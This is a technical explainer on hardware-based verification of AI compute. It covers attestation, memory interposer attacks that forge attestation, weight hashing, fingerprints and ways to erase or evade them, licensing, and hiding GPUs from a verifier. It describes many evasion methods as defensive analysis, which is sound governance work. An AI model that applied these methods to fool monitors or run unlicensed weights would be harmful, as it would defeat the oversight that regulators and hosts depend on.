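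Confidential computing reduces performance only slightly. In Nvidia's tests of a B300 server running Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, it reduced output by between 1.0% and 7.5%. The loss averaged about 5% for inputs of 1,024 tokens and 3% for inputs of 8,192. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but output fell by 2% or less in only two of the 14 settings it tested.

Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting the instructions and data that travel between the processor and the GPU. The figures are the vendor's own measurements on a single model, taken after engineers had tuned the software for confidential mode. Workloads that move more data between the two could slow down more. If the figures are roughly right, a host would have little basis for objecting to attestation on grounds of speed.

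### Valid reports that mislead

A valid report can still mislead the verifier about what the server is doing. The simplest reason is that the measurement leaves something out. The security firm Trail of Bits found such omissions repeatedly when it audited WhatsApp's private AI service. As Gloria Z recounts, a program's behaviour can depend on feature flags, environment variables and startup options. If the measurement omits these, an attacker can change what the program does without changing its hash. She thinks this may be the most likely way for attestation to fail.

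If a setting outside the measurement can turn off the program that hashes the weights in the approved virtual machine, Harbour could disable the check and still send the verifier a report that passes, because the approved software is unchanged. Tinfoil addresses this by including the configuration file in the launch measurement and having the first boot program enforce it.

Harbour could also change the software after launch, and a new signature an hour later may confirm only that the machine started correctly. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. This suits a developer who wants to know that a server is safe before sending it a key, but Harbour may run the model for months after that.

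Confidential computing usually protects a customer who wants the software to stay unchanged, so an attacker needs a kernel flaw to replace a program or shared library. Harbour, however, is the customer, and customers normally have administrator rights on the machines they rent. It could replace either one with an ordinary command. To prevent this, the verifier would have to accept only a stripped-down virtual machine without a command line, remote login or tools for installing software. Companies that run private AI services already build such machines for their own use, but a film studio's engineers would find one very inconvenient to work in.

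Outdated firmware is a different problem, because the report lists firmware versions but the verifier has to know which ones have become unsafe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of an attack in which the attacker starts an old TEE program that has a known flaw but is still accepted by the key-management service. The program's report is genuine, and the attacker uses the flaw to reach the key. The remedy is to withdraw approval from old versions promptly.

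Nvidia helps somewhat by preventing downgrades. Its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that eight-GPU Hopper servers with firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot go back to version 1.7.1 or earlier. A verifier would still have to decide how long honest hosts may take to install an update. Thousands of customers may lose service if it refuses the old version immediately, but allowing a month would give Harbour that long to use the flaw.

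Even a complete and current measurement identifies only the compiled program. Auditors usually read the source code, so they need a way to confirm that the program was compiled from it. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the same source and get a bit-for-bit identical file. This takes considerable discipline, because ordinary build tools often produce slightly different files on different computers. When a build isn't reproducible, auditors can analyse the compiled program directly or rely on a trusted company to build it.

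Attackers can also target the build tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk on Intel's earlier TEE technology, SGX, which showed that developers downloaded their build tools from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. Someone with access to the network could have added malicious code before the program was built and measured.

Even without such tampering, the approved program may have bugs. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* excludes application vulnerabilities from the threats that confidential containers protect against. That is reasonable for a privacy product, where the customer wants its own program to be safe. But a bug in the checking program could let a customer run stolen weights, so that program should be small and do nothing but check weights.

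The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer, Nvidia, to fuse the keys, sign the firmware, publish the expected measurements and run a service that checks them. If someone stole Nvidia's signing keys, or a government forced the company to misuse them, these safeguards could all fail together. Harbour probably can't do either. The host's government has more reason to worry, since it would be letting a foreign company's closed firmware into its data centers.

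Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with TEEs is that hardware is hard to audit. OpenTitan, Caliptra and other projects publish open designs for security chips, and a scheme could require signatures from more than one party. Engineers could also derive a chip's identity from tiny physical variations in the silicon, so the manufacturer would not have to generate and keep a secret for it. None of this would let outsiders inspect the accelerator itself, which contains far more circuitry than a security chip.

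### Attacks on the server's memory

In 2025, researchers demonstrated three attacks that let a person with physical access to a server defeat its attestation cheaply. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail, and a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory.

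| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | What the researchers compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Protected memory on Intel SGX; attestation of AMD confidential virtual machines |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The attestation key of an Intel SGX server |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, including for confidential virtual machines; secret keys inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

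TEE.fail matters most here because it works on DDR5, the memory in current servers, including those that hold Nvidia's confidential GPUs. The researchers used the stolen Intel key to forge the processor's half of the evidence. The other half was a genuine GPU report, so they didn't have to extract a key from a GPU. An AI workload could then appear to be in a protected environment when it had no protection. The attack worked because the binding between the two reports depends on trustworthy software in the virtual machine, and if the processor's report is forged, nothing guarantees that this software is there.

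The processors encrypt their memory, but to save time and space they encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way every time. An observer can therefore recognise repetitions and gradually work out secrets. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the same danger for the connection between the processor and the GPU. Nvidia avoids it by mixing a counter into the encryption, which makes identical messages look different and allows recorded messages to be detected if someone sends them again. Doing the same for a server's entire main memory would slow the server down and use some of the memory to store counters.

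Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia's position is less clear. In its white paper, Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", but it also lists protection against interposers on memory connections as a goal and calls such attacks basic. The 2025 attacks used interposers on the processor's memory, which Nvidia doesn't make but its confidential mode relies on.

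Someone who steals an attestation key can sign false reports without the original server, giving any measurement the verifier requires. These reports carry valid signatures, and Help Net Security notes that a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has extracted the key from the hardware. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after someone discovers the theft. A verifier that keeps a record of each chip might detect signs of the theft if one processor seemed to be in two places at once or its reports covered more GPUs than a server can hold.

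Software can also attack a TEE from the outside. A side-channel attack infers secrets from indirect signs, such as timing or power use. In the Spectre and Foreshadow attacks, programs on the same machine exploited the way processors work ahead on instructions they may not need. Plundervolt altered the processor's voltage to cause errors that leaked keys, and CounterSEVeillance read secrets from performance counters. Nvidia turns off the performance counters in full confidential mode, along with a debugging port and most of technicians' usual remote-management access.

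Manufacturers can often fix side channels with an update, though it usually reduces speed. The memory attacks are harder to fix because they depend on how the processor encrypts its memory, and a host cannot change that on servers it has already bought. Intel's and AMD's current products do not meet RAND's condition on physical attacks.

### A host that opens its own servers

Harbour cannot carry out these memory attacks on its own. It would instead have to find a flaw in software or firmware, which the manufacturer can patch once someone reports it. The host can open the server. It can also buy an identical machine, practise on it for months and bring in outside experts, and the verifier will see nothing unusual on the network.

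The confidential computing industry's consortium aims to make such attacks uneconomical rather than impossible, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain. A host would probably not risk its reputation to read a hospital's records, but access to a stolen frontier model could be worth far more than the few hundred dollars the equipment costs. In a normal rental, the customer checks the attestation because it wants protection from the host. But if Harbour and the host are working together, both want the verifier to believe a false report, so nobody on site has a reason to object.

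Locked cages and security cameras help against a dishonest technician, but a host that wants to cheat controls both. The verifier would therefore need cameras and seals of its own, or visits from an inspector it trusts. A seal across a server's case can show that someone has opened the case, though not stop them. Routine maintenance makes seals hard to use, because memory modules and fans often fail in a large data center and every repair breaks a seal. An inspector would have to attend each repair, or the host would have to record it on video and apply a new numbered seal.

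An inspector who opens a server could spot an interposer fairly easily, because it sits visibly between the memory module and its socket. But the host can remove the interposer after extracting the key, so finding none during an inspection is weak evidence that the key hasn't been extracted. A seal that has stayed intact since the server was installed is much stronger evidence.

The host could also take the key from a server that no inspector has ever seen, perhaps one it bought second-hand, and use that key to sign reports for the sealed machines. Seals alone can't prevent that, so the verifier would need a register of the chips in each inspected server and would have to reject reports from any other chip, even a genuine one. Each server would have to be registered before anyone has had a chance to tamper with it, ideally at the factory or on delivery.

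The self-erasing enclosures that Petrie and Aarne propose would leave an inspector less to do, because a server that still answered correctly would probably not have been opened. However, an enclosure around the accelerator would not protect the processor's memory, where the attacks of 2025 took place. Either the enclosure would have to cover that memory too, or the weight check would have to run entirely inside the accelerator's enclosure and sign its own report.

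How much of this is worthwhile depends on the host. A large cloud company with hundreds of thousands of accelerators would be foolish to risk its business for the rent on 16 of them, so ordinary attestation with occasional inspections may be enough. But Harbour's owners could set up a small hosting company and buy the servers in its name. That company would have no honest customers to lose, so a verifier should accept its reports only if the servers have been sealed and inspected from the day they arrived.

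## Recognising approved weights and catching disguised ones

Sealing and inspection help a verifier trust what a server reports about its hardware and software. The verifier still has to find out which model Harbour has loaded. A model's weights are a long list of numbers, and a hash identifies that exact list, but the hash no longer matches if anyone changes even one number.

### One hash for a two-terabyte model

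Hashing a two-terabyte model as a single file would be awkward, because a computer has to read the file from start to finish to get the hash. Harbour has also spread its model over 16 accelerators, so no chip holds all of it. A Merkle tree solves both problems. The developer cuts the file into pieces and hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and continues until a single hash remains. This last hash is the root. For a file in four pieces:

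left = hash(hash of piece 1 + hash of piece 2)

right = hash(hash of piece 3 + hash of piece 4)

root = hash(left + right)

The plus signs again mean joining end to end. Changing a single number in any piece changes the root. An accelerator that holds only piece 3 can check it by recomputing the root from that piece and two extra hashes, the one for piece 4 and the left-hand one. If the developer cuts the model into 2,048 pieces of about a gigabyte, each check needs 11 extra hashes. The 16 accelerators can check their pieces at the same time, and the developer has to sign only the root.

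The hashing method has to be exact. Gloria Z warns that a badly designed one could give two very different models the same hash without anyone breaking the hash function. Suppose a developer wants to hide its model's design, so it hashes the numbers 1, 2, 3 and −1 without recording how to arrange them. One program could read them as the rows of a small table and another as the columns, giving two different models with the same hash.

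Many programs convert weights to a more compact number format as they load them, and a hash taken before the conversion does not cover the numbers the chip uses. The check should therefore come after the last conversion, and the hash should cover the order, shape and format of the weights. A model that customers run in three formats then needs three hashes.

Companies already sign models for another purpose, which is to let customers check who published a model and whether anyone has altered it since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a tool called Model Signing that hashes the files in a model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list. Nvidia signs the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

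Such a signature shows where a model came from but not who may run it. If the intruder took the developer's signature along with the weights, Harbour's copy would pass the check because it is identical to the original.

Besides the root hash and the permitted accelerators, a weight licence would have to list the programs that may load the weights and specify whether the customer may adapt them. An expiry date would limit the damage if someone tricked the issuer, and a serial number would let the issuer withdraw one licence without affecting the others. The issuer would sign all of this together, so that nobody could attach an honest customer's list of accelerators to Harbour's hash.

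### The same model in a different file

A thief can change every hash in the tree without changing what the model does. A small example shows how. In a neural network, each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Take a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

W1 = [[1, 2], [3, −1]]

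W2 = [1, 2]

Each row of W1 holds the incoming weights of one neuron. W2 holds the weights that the output applies to the two neurons. For the input (1, 1):

first neuron: 1×1 + 2×1 = 3

second neuron: 3×1 + (−1)×1 = 2

output: 1×3 + 2×2 = 7

Both sums are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone. Now swap the two neurons in both layers:

W1 = [[3, −1], [1, 2]]

W2 = [2, 1]

output: 2×2 + 1×3 = 7

The output is the same for every input because the network adds the same two products, only in a different order. But the numbers in the file are also reordered, so its hash is completely different.

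The neurons in a real model can be reordered in far more ways. Llama 2 7B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 blocks, each with a layer of 11,008 neurons. The number of possible orderings for just one of those layers has almost 40,000 digits, so a blocklist could never hold the hashes of all the shuffled copies. *SELF* (2025) reports that such reordering changes the weights greatly but hardly changes the model's outputs.

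Harbour might change the hash without trying to hide anything, because routine changes to a model's weights produce a new hash. Engineers often quantise a model, which means storing each weight less precisely to save memory. Going from two bytes per weight to half a byte would shrink Harbour's model from two terabytes to 500 gigabytes, so Harbour could rent fewer accelerators. Harbour might also fine-tune the model by training it a little further on its own data, or merge it with another model by averaging their weights.

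A blocklist of hashes might still catch a thief who carelessly leaves the weights unaltered, but it is poor protection against a state's intelligence service, which is unlikely to make that mistake.

### Fingerprints that survive a disguise

Researchers have looked for properties of the weights that stay the same, or nearly the same, when someone alters a model. The small network above has one. Multiplying its two layers together gives the same result before and after the swap:

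before: [1×1 + 2×3, 1×2 + 2×(−1)] = [7, 0]

after: [2×3 + 1×1, 2×(−1) + 1×2] = [7, 0]

The shuffling cancels out in the product because the second layer undoes the first layer's reordering. Rescaling also cancels out if someone doubles a neuron's incoming weights and halves its outgoing ones. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) builds a fingerprint from such products.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, develop the idea into a test of whether two models share an ancestor. Modern language models consist of a stack of blocks, each of which adds a small correction to the data passing through it. The test multiplies the matrices inside each block to get one square matrix, M. Training gives M a strong diagonal in every model of this type, so the diagonal would make unrelated models look alike. The test subtracts that shared part and keeps the rest:

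R = M − (average of M's diagonal) × I

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The test then pairs the blocks of the two models and measures how closely their R matrices point in the same direction. The score is the average over all blocks, and it is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

The researchers trained small language models with about 30 million parameters, altered them in various ways and compared each altered copy with its original.

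| Model compared with the original | Average score |
|---|---|
| Quantised copy | 0.999 |
| Copy with a small adapter merged in | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.980 |
| Copy with 30–70% of its weights deleted | 0.937 |
| Unrelated model | 0.003 |
| Model distilled from the original | 0.002 |

The lowest score for any altered copy was 0.855 and the highest for any other model was 0.004, so the test classified all 45 of these pairs correctly. The distilled models scored close to zero, so fingerprints cannot detect distillation.

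On public models, the test compared Llama 2 7B with three known descendants and seven models of the same design that other groups had trained independently. Two descendants scored above 0.99. The third, Code Llama, scored 0.336 because Meta had trained it much further on computer code. Thakur and Khoury write that all seven unrelated models scored below 0.00005, although their table lists one at 0.0004, which is still far below Code Llama's score.

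*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares the order of neurons in two models. Neuron 500 in a fine-tuned copy resembles neuron 500 in the original, but there is no reason to expect this in separately trained models, because training begins with random weights. The test pairs each neuron with the most similar one in the other model and checks how well the pairs follow the original order. It gives a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this good if the models were independent.

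The researchers ran the test on the 210 pairs formed by 21 public models with the same design as Llama 2 7B. It identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount Meta originally used to train Llama 2.

They also tested Miqu-70B, a rare example of a leaked model. An anonymous user posted it online in 2024, and it turned out to be an internal model that the French company Mistral had shared privately with early customers. The test showed that Mistral had built it from Meta's Llama 2 70B.

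Shuffling the neurons defeats this first test, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second. Each neuron in these models receives two separate signals, and anyone who moves the neuron has to move both together. The second test matches the two models' neurons by one signal, then by the other, and checks whether the two matchings agree. In related models they agree no matter how much someone has shuffled the neurons, but in unrelated models they agree only by chance. The test also works between models of different designs, and it identified which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

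False alarms are harder to assess, because the studies compared few unrelated models. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the second test's p-values were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, so a threshold of 1% would flag about one unrelated pair in a hundred. The p-values for related pairs were so close to zero that a verifier could set the threshold far lower, but nobody has confirmed on thousands of unrelated models that the test stays accurate at such low thresholds.

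Thakur and Khoury set their threshold at the highest score of any unrelated model in their set. With n such models, their method guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 1/(n + 1). For the seven unrelated models with designs like Llama 2's, that limit is 1/8, or 12.5%. The true rate is probably much lower, given the gap in the scores, but a company that could lose its service because of a false alarm would want better evidence.

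### Deliberate removal

Harbour has a reason to hide where its model came from, unlike someone who fine-tunes a model for a hospital. The simplest disguises do not work against the newer fingerprints. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the neurons of public models with seven or eight billion parameters, their fingerprint score changed by less than one part in ten million, while a direct comparison of the weights lost more than 93% of its signal.

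Thakur and Khoury also tried to erase the fingerprint. Pushing the score down to the threshold made the model about 1.5% worse, and pushing it reliably below the threshold made it about 12% worse. Harbour would gladly accept the smaller loss, and a thief with no other way to run the model might accept even the larger one. The network in this experiment was tiny, and Thakur and Khoury do not claim that the figures hold for other models or for attackers who spend more on the attempt. Their score is also vulnerable to another kind of rearrangement, which they discount because of a design detail that today's main models share.

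Zhu and colleagues tested a stronger disguise. They took Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, replaced one layer with another twice as wide, and trained the new layer from scratch to imitate the old one. They did this for each of the 32 layers in turn, and their second test identified the model every time. They call this a "somewhat strong" adversary, which seems fair because a determined thief could retrain many layers at once, though that would take more computing time and probably reduce the model's quality.

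Heavy fine-tuning can also weaken a fingerprint. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that match scores for two weight-based fingerprints dropped clearly on some fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, while scores for its new method stayed close to a perfect match.

A thief could also put the stolen weights into a model with a different structure. According to *FNF* (2026), most fingerprints then no longer apply, because they assume that both models have the same structure. Thakur and Khoury's test, for instance, requires the same number of blocks and the same width. *FNF*'s own fingerprint is meant to work across different structures, and it gave one related pair of models a moderate to strong score of 0.58.

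All of these tests need access to the weights. A verifier who can only question the model and read its answers is in a much weaker position. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten fingerprints that are checked this way and defeated eight of them every time, with little harm to the model. This is a good reason to check the weights inside the rented machine.

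Fingerprints are poorly suited to checks on the chip itself. For Llama 2 7B, Thakur and Khoury's method produces 32 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, which take up about a gigabyte at two bytes per number, compared with 32 bytes for a typical hash. The developer would also have to send this fingerprint to every data center in the scheme, and because it is calculated from the secret weights, it might reveal a good deal about the model. It makes more sense to compare fingerprints in one well-guarded place, such as the office that issues weight licences.

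### Two million models and their owners

An allowlist blocks a disguised copy of a stolen model without needing the model's fingerprint, because the copy has no licence. But whenever an honest customer alters a file, someone has to approve the new version.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of more than two million public models on the website Hugging Face by 2025, and notes that users increasingly upload adapted versions of existing models. An official who approved one model a minute, day and night, would need almost four years to approve two million. The count has presumably grown since, and it excludes models that companies keep to themselves.

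Most of these models are probably far too small to interest Harbour's owners, so the scheme could exempt small models, but the size limit would have to be low. A trillion-parameter model split across 16 accelerators puts only about 62 billion parameters on each chip, so a limit of 100 billion per chip would allow it. A limit of 5 billion per chip would force Harbour to spread the model over at least 200 accelerators, which would be expensive and slow.

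For the larger models, several parties could do the approving.

| Who approves | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer signs its own models | It knows them and can sign at once | Harbour can call itself a developer |
| The host signs what its customers upload | It knows its customers and can act within hours | It earns rent from Harbour and cannot tell what the weights are |
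| A government keeps the list | It can compare new models with registered ones | It is slow, and it gains power over what customers may run |
| Software approves copies made from licensed models | It needs no human review | It depends on trustworthy hardware and a strict list of permitted changes |

Established developers could sign the models they publish, which would cover most customers who run a popular model unchanged. A host could approve models for customers it knows well, if it were liable for mistakes. A newly trained model from an unknown company would need the closest review, and a government or a body it appoints seems best placed to do that. Most of the volume, however, consists of adapted copies of licensed models.

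Software might be able to handle those copies. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves how one model came from another. It runs inside a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100. Before changing a model, it hashes the original weights, the settings, the training data and the type of change. Afterwards, it hashes the new weights, adds the GPU's attestation and has the processor sign the whole record. Anyone who trusts Intel and Nvidia can check the record without seeing the model or the data.

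The researchers built this for companies that have to prove facts about their models to regulators and customers. A licensing authority could use the same record to approve a hospital's fine-tuned model automatically, as long as the original model had a licence. Each later version's record could refer to the previous one, creating a chain back to a model that a person had approved.

The prototype worked on models with roughly four to eight billion parameters. In the talk *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan, one of the researchers, puts the extra running time at 0.09% to 1.35% for fine-tuning and 4.7% for quantising. Fine-tuning slowed down more when the training data stayed on disk, because the system then had to hash each record as it read it. These figures suggest that speed would not be an obstacle, at least for models that fit on one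 GPU.

Chantasantitam and colleagues leave physical attacks out of account, so the authority would have to accept records only from sealed and inspected servers.

The list of permitted changes also needs care. Merging is an obvious danger, because a "merge" of 1% licensed model and 99% stolen model is effectively the stolen model. Automatic approval would have to require a licence for every model in the merge.

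Adapters, small sets of extra weights that the program adds to a model so that a customer can customise it without storing a whole new copy, raise a similar problem. Without a size limit, an adapter could replace the licensed weights entirely. A common type consists of two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as the layer it changes. For a layer of 4,096 by 11,008 weights, a typical adapter has about 121,000 numbers, compared with 45 million in the layer itself. A limit near the typical adapter's size would leave no room to hide another model in it.

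### A stolen model under another name

Harbour could also apply for a licence by submitting the stolen weights, slightly altered, as a model it had trained itself. The authority could then ask for evidence of the training. A small translation company with no record of renting thousands of accelerators would struggle to explain where it got a trillion-parameter model. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system can also produce a signed record of a full training run, but they tested this only on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Companies that trained their models before such records existed would need another way to qualify.

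The authority could also compare the fingerprint of each new model with those of closed models that developers had registered. This could catch a stolen model even if its developer had not noticed the theft. But if applicants submitted two million models and developers had registered 20 closed ones, the authority would make 40 million comparisons. At a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 comparisons, it would get 4,000 false matches. The published studies are much too small to show that the real rate is lower, so a person should examine each match before the authority refuses a model.

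Harbour could instead present its model as an adapted version of an open one. This should be easier to catch, because the authority can check whether the model resembles its supposed parent, and creating a resemblance is probably harder than removing one. However, *SELF* considers an attacker who retrains a stolen model until its fingerprint looks like that of an unrelated model, so the authority could not assume this check would work. It would be wise to use several different fingerprints and keep some secret.

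Even a correct match does not show which of two models came first. Thakur and Khoury's score is the same in both directions, so if Harbour registered its copy early enough, it could accuse the real developer of theft. Developers could prevent this by registering the root hash of each model, with a date, as soon as training ends.

The remaining danger is a bad approver. If 50 companies can sign licences, Harbour needs to deceive or bribe only one of them. The scheme would need a public record of who approved what and a way to cancel every licence signed by a careless approver. Everyone would be reluctant to do this because it would also cut off that approver's honest customers.

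### Weights that arrive as data

All of this assumes that the chip can distinguish weights from other numbers. An accelerator multiplies tables of numbers, and its hardware doesn't mark which table is the model and which is the user's input. In the small network above, the chip multiplies W1 by (1, 1). If an approved program let customers upload any two tables and multiply them, Harbour could do the same calculation by uploading W1 and (1, 1). The machine would accurately report that it was running an approved program and had loaded no model.

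A real language model involves many more steps, but the difficulty is the same. Any approved program that can carry out those steps on data the customer supplies can run an unlicensed model. Programs that run scripts are the clearest case, because approving one amounts to approving every script a customer might write. This is a large part of why a customer's declaration is so hard to check, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

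The scheme therefore has to restrict programs as well as weights. A program for serving a language model could qualify fairly easily if it loads weights only from licensed files and accepts only text from users. A prompt of 8,192 tokens takes up a few tens of kilobytes, while Harbour's model takes up two terabytes. An approved program could cap the size of each request and clear data from memory between requests to prevent users from bringing in a model piece by piece.

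The hospital would hardly notice this restriction if it uses a standard program to run a licensed model. But the film studio's engineers write their own rendering software and change it every week, and each new version would need approval before it could run on the restricted machines. A cap on the size of the studio's data would be useless, because it works with video files of many gigabytes.

A university group that invents new kinds of models would be worse off still. Its researchers write new code for the accelerator every day, run it once and throw it away. No reviewer could keep up, and it is often impossible to tell from unfamiliar code alone whether it could be used to run a stolen model.

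Hosts could reduce the burden by offering the fixed command set that Petrie and Aarne describe, with the licence check built into the command that loads weights. This would suit many ordinary uses of AI, but not people who need a command that does not exist yet. The designers would also have to make sure that the other commands could not be combined to implement a language model.

A host could instead keep some machines unrestricted and rent them only to customers it had checked carefully. The university could then work as before. But the chips would add no protection on those machines, so the host would have to rely on its knowledge of its customers. Harbour's owners would also have a strong reason to set up a convincing research company.

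Another option is to let customers run any program but slow the chip when the workload looks like a forbidden kind. A chip maker has already tried this with a different workload.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying large numbers of graphics cards that Nvidia meant for gamers. Nvidia responded in February with a limiter on a new card, the GeForce RTX 3060. The driver checked for signs of the calculation that Ethereum mining requires and, when it found them, cut the mining speed by about half, while games still ran at full speed. The driver, firmware and chip also checked one another, so owners could not simply remove the limiter.

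The first version of the limiter worked for about three weeks. In March Nvidia mistakenly left internal code in a public test driver, and that code lifted the limit on some systems. Copies spread quickly, and Nvidia could not recall them. It then released new versions of its cards with a limiter that the old driver could not switch off.

Mining programs gradually overcame the new limiter as well. One had recovered about 70% of normal speed by August 2021, and another had restored full speed by May 2022. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

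Nvidia had an easier task than a weight check would, because Ethereum mining is a single, published calculation that uses memory in a distinctive way and looks quite different from a game. A stolen language model uses the same operations as a licensed one, so a limiter that detects patterns could not slow Harbour's model without slowing every other customer's. It could be useful only on machines that a host had set aside for other work, such as physics simulations, where nobody would be expected to run a language model. Even there, it might slow some simulations by mistake, because they also multiply large tables of numbers.

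Unlike Harbour, the miners also owned their cards, so they could try one program after another at home, choose which driver to install and share what they learned with thousands of others who wanted the same thing. A host controls the firmware on the machines it rents out and can install a fix without asking Harbour. If the host is honest, a flaw might therefore last days or weeks instead of the life of the card.

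A mistake like Nvidia's test driver would matter more for a weight check than it did for the mining limit. A single validly signed release with the check switched off would unlock every accelerator that accepted it. Verifiers would have to reject that release as soon as anyone noticed the mistake, but chips that refuse unlicensed weights without contacting a verifier would keep running it until the host replaced it.

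## Accounting for every accelerator and every hour

A weight check covers only the machines that run it. A host that was helping Harbour could show the verifier an attested virtual machine with a licensed model inside, then start a second virtual machine for the stolen model. TEEs isolate the two machines from each other, so the attested one cannot report on its neighbour. Gloria Z calls this a "gaping hole" in plans to base oversight on TEEs. Her example is a data center with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations a second, where the host hides 1% of the capacity:

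1% × 10,000 = 100 GPUs

100 × 10^15 operations a second × 8.64 million seconds (100 days) ≈ 10^24 operations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed a treaty with a strict threshold of 10^24 operations, so hiding 1% of the GPUs for roughly 100 days would be enough to reach it.

The total matters most for training. For someone who already has the weights, the number of GPUs matters more. The same 1% is 100 GPUs running around the clock, enough to run six copies of Harbour's model at once. Harbour needs only one copy, which takes 16 GPUs, or 0.16% of the data center, so a verifier who accounted for 99% of the GPUs could easily miss it.

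The host's declarations therefore have to be complete as well as accurate. For an honest host, this is mostly bookkeeping. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record which accelerators each customer uses and for how long, along with power draw and network traffic, for billing and fraud detection. A dishonest host would falsify these records, so the verifier needs evidence that the host can't simply make up. Gloria Z lists completeness among the problems that still have no settled design.

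### Locked chips and a register of serial numbers

The surest remedy would be a GPU that can run only attested work. Its firmware would lock the chip at every restart and unlock it only for a program on the verifier's list. The host could still start a second virtual machine, but that machine could not use any GPU. The verifier would not need to count GPUs, because any unreported GPU would be idle.

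No current product appears to work this way. Because confidential mode is optional, a host can restart a server without it overnight and turn it back on in the morning. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to remove the ordinary mode that many customers use. On-chip metering would need comparable changes, and Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years before enough chips had it.

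Until then, the verifier could expand its register of inspected chips to list the serial number and key of every GPU in the data center, and require each GPU to send a signed report every hour. For 10,000 GPUs, that is 240,000 reports a day, which a computer can easily check. If Harbour were using a GPU in an unattested machine, that GPU would miss its report, and no other GPU could sign in its place.

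The host could explain the silence by reporting that the GPU is broken. Accelerators fail often enough in large clusters that O'Gara and colleagues list replacements as a practical difficulty for any scheme that ties chips together. If 1% of the GPUs were normally out for repair, 100 "broken" ones would not look suspicious. The verifier could ask the host to hand over broken GPUs or let an inspector see them, which would work for 16 GPUs but be tedious for thousands.

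The host could also send a report on the hour and switch machines a minute later. Unpredictable reporting times would make this riskier. A counter in the chip that went up at every restart and could never go down would be better still, because the switch would show up in the next report. A register can't help with chips outside the scheme.

### Leaving no room for a second model

A hidden model takes up memory, and the verifier can test whether that memory is free. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that fills part of a GPU's memory with random data that cannot be compressed. At an unpredictable moment, the verifier sends a fresh random number, and the GPU has to combine it with the stored data in a long calculation that reads from scattered locations in memory. The GPU can finish quickly only if the data is still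 in its own fast memory. If the host has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for something else, the answer arrives late.

The researchers tried this on an H100 with 60 gigabytes of test data. Answers came more than 350 milliseconds later when the data was in main memory, so the two cases were easy to tell apart. They then ran language models alongside the test. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, did not fit in the remaining memory, so some of the test data moved to main memory, causing a detectable delay. The test hardly slowed the models down because it runs only occasionally.

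Harbour's model needs about 125 gigabytes on each of its 16 GPUs. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so 60 gigabytes of test data would leave too little room for the model. But if Harbour stored each weight in half a byte, the model would need only 31 gigabytes per GPU and would fit beside the test data. To prevent this, the verifier would have to fill almost all the memory that the declared job was not using. To check the memory that the job was using, Gloria Z suggests asking for a quick calculation on the declared weights, which a GPU could not complete in time unless they were loaded.

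Monfared and colleagues designed the test for cases where nobody can trust the GPU or the host, so it doesn't rely on the chip's signature. As a result, another GPU of the same model could answer instead, a limitation they accept. A host with a few spare GPUs could use them to pass the test for the ones Harbour was using. Testing every GPU on the register at once would prevent this, as would requiring each chip to sign its answer. The researchers haven't measured how often the test would wrongly flag an honest host or miss a dishonest one, so its reliability across thousands of GPUs is unknown.

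### Running logged jobs again

If the host can't leave a GPU off the register or pretend it is idle, it has to log a false entry claiming that the GPU was doing legitimate work. In the kind of log that Gloria Z describes, each entry records the server, the time, and hashes of the model, the input and the output. The host has to keep the original model and data. An auditor picks entries at random and reruns the jobs inside a protected virtual machine.

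The rerun can reveal two kinds of lie. If the host named the wrong model, the output won't match. If it exaggerated the size of the job, the rerun will use fewer GPU-hours than the host logged. For example, if the log shows ten GPU-hours for a job that takes one, the other nine are unaccounted for.

Comparing outputs is harder than it sounds, because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question on different machines. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits:

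(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010

A GPU adds many thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware and on how many customers' requests it is processing together. A different order usually changes the result only slightly, but that can be enough to change one token of the output, and then everything after it can change too. A language model also normally chooses each token partly at random.

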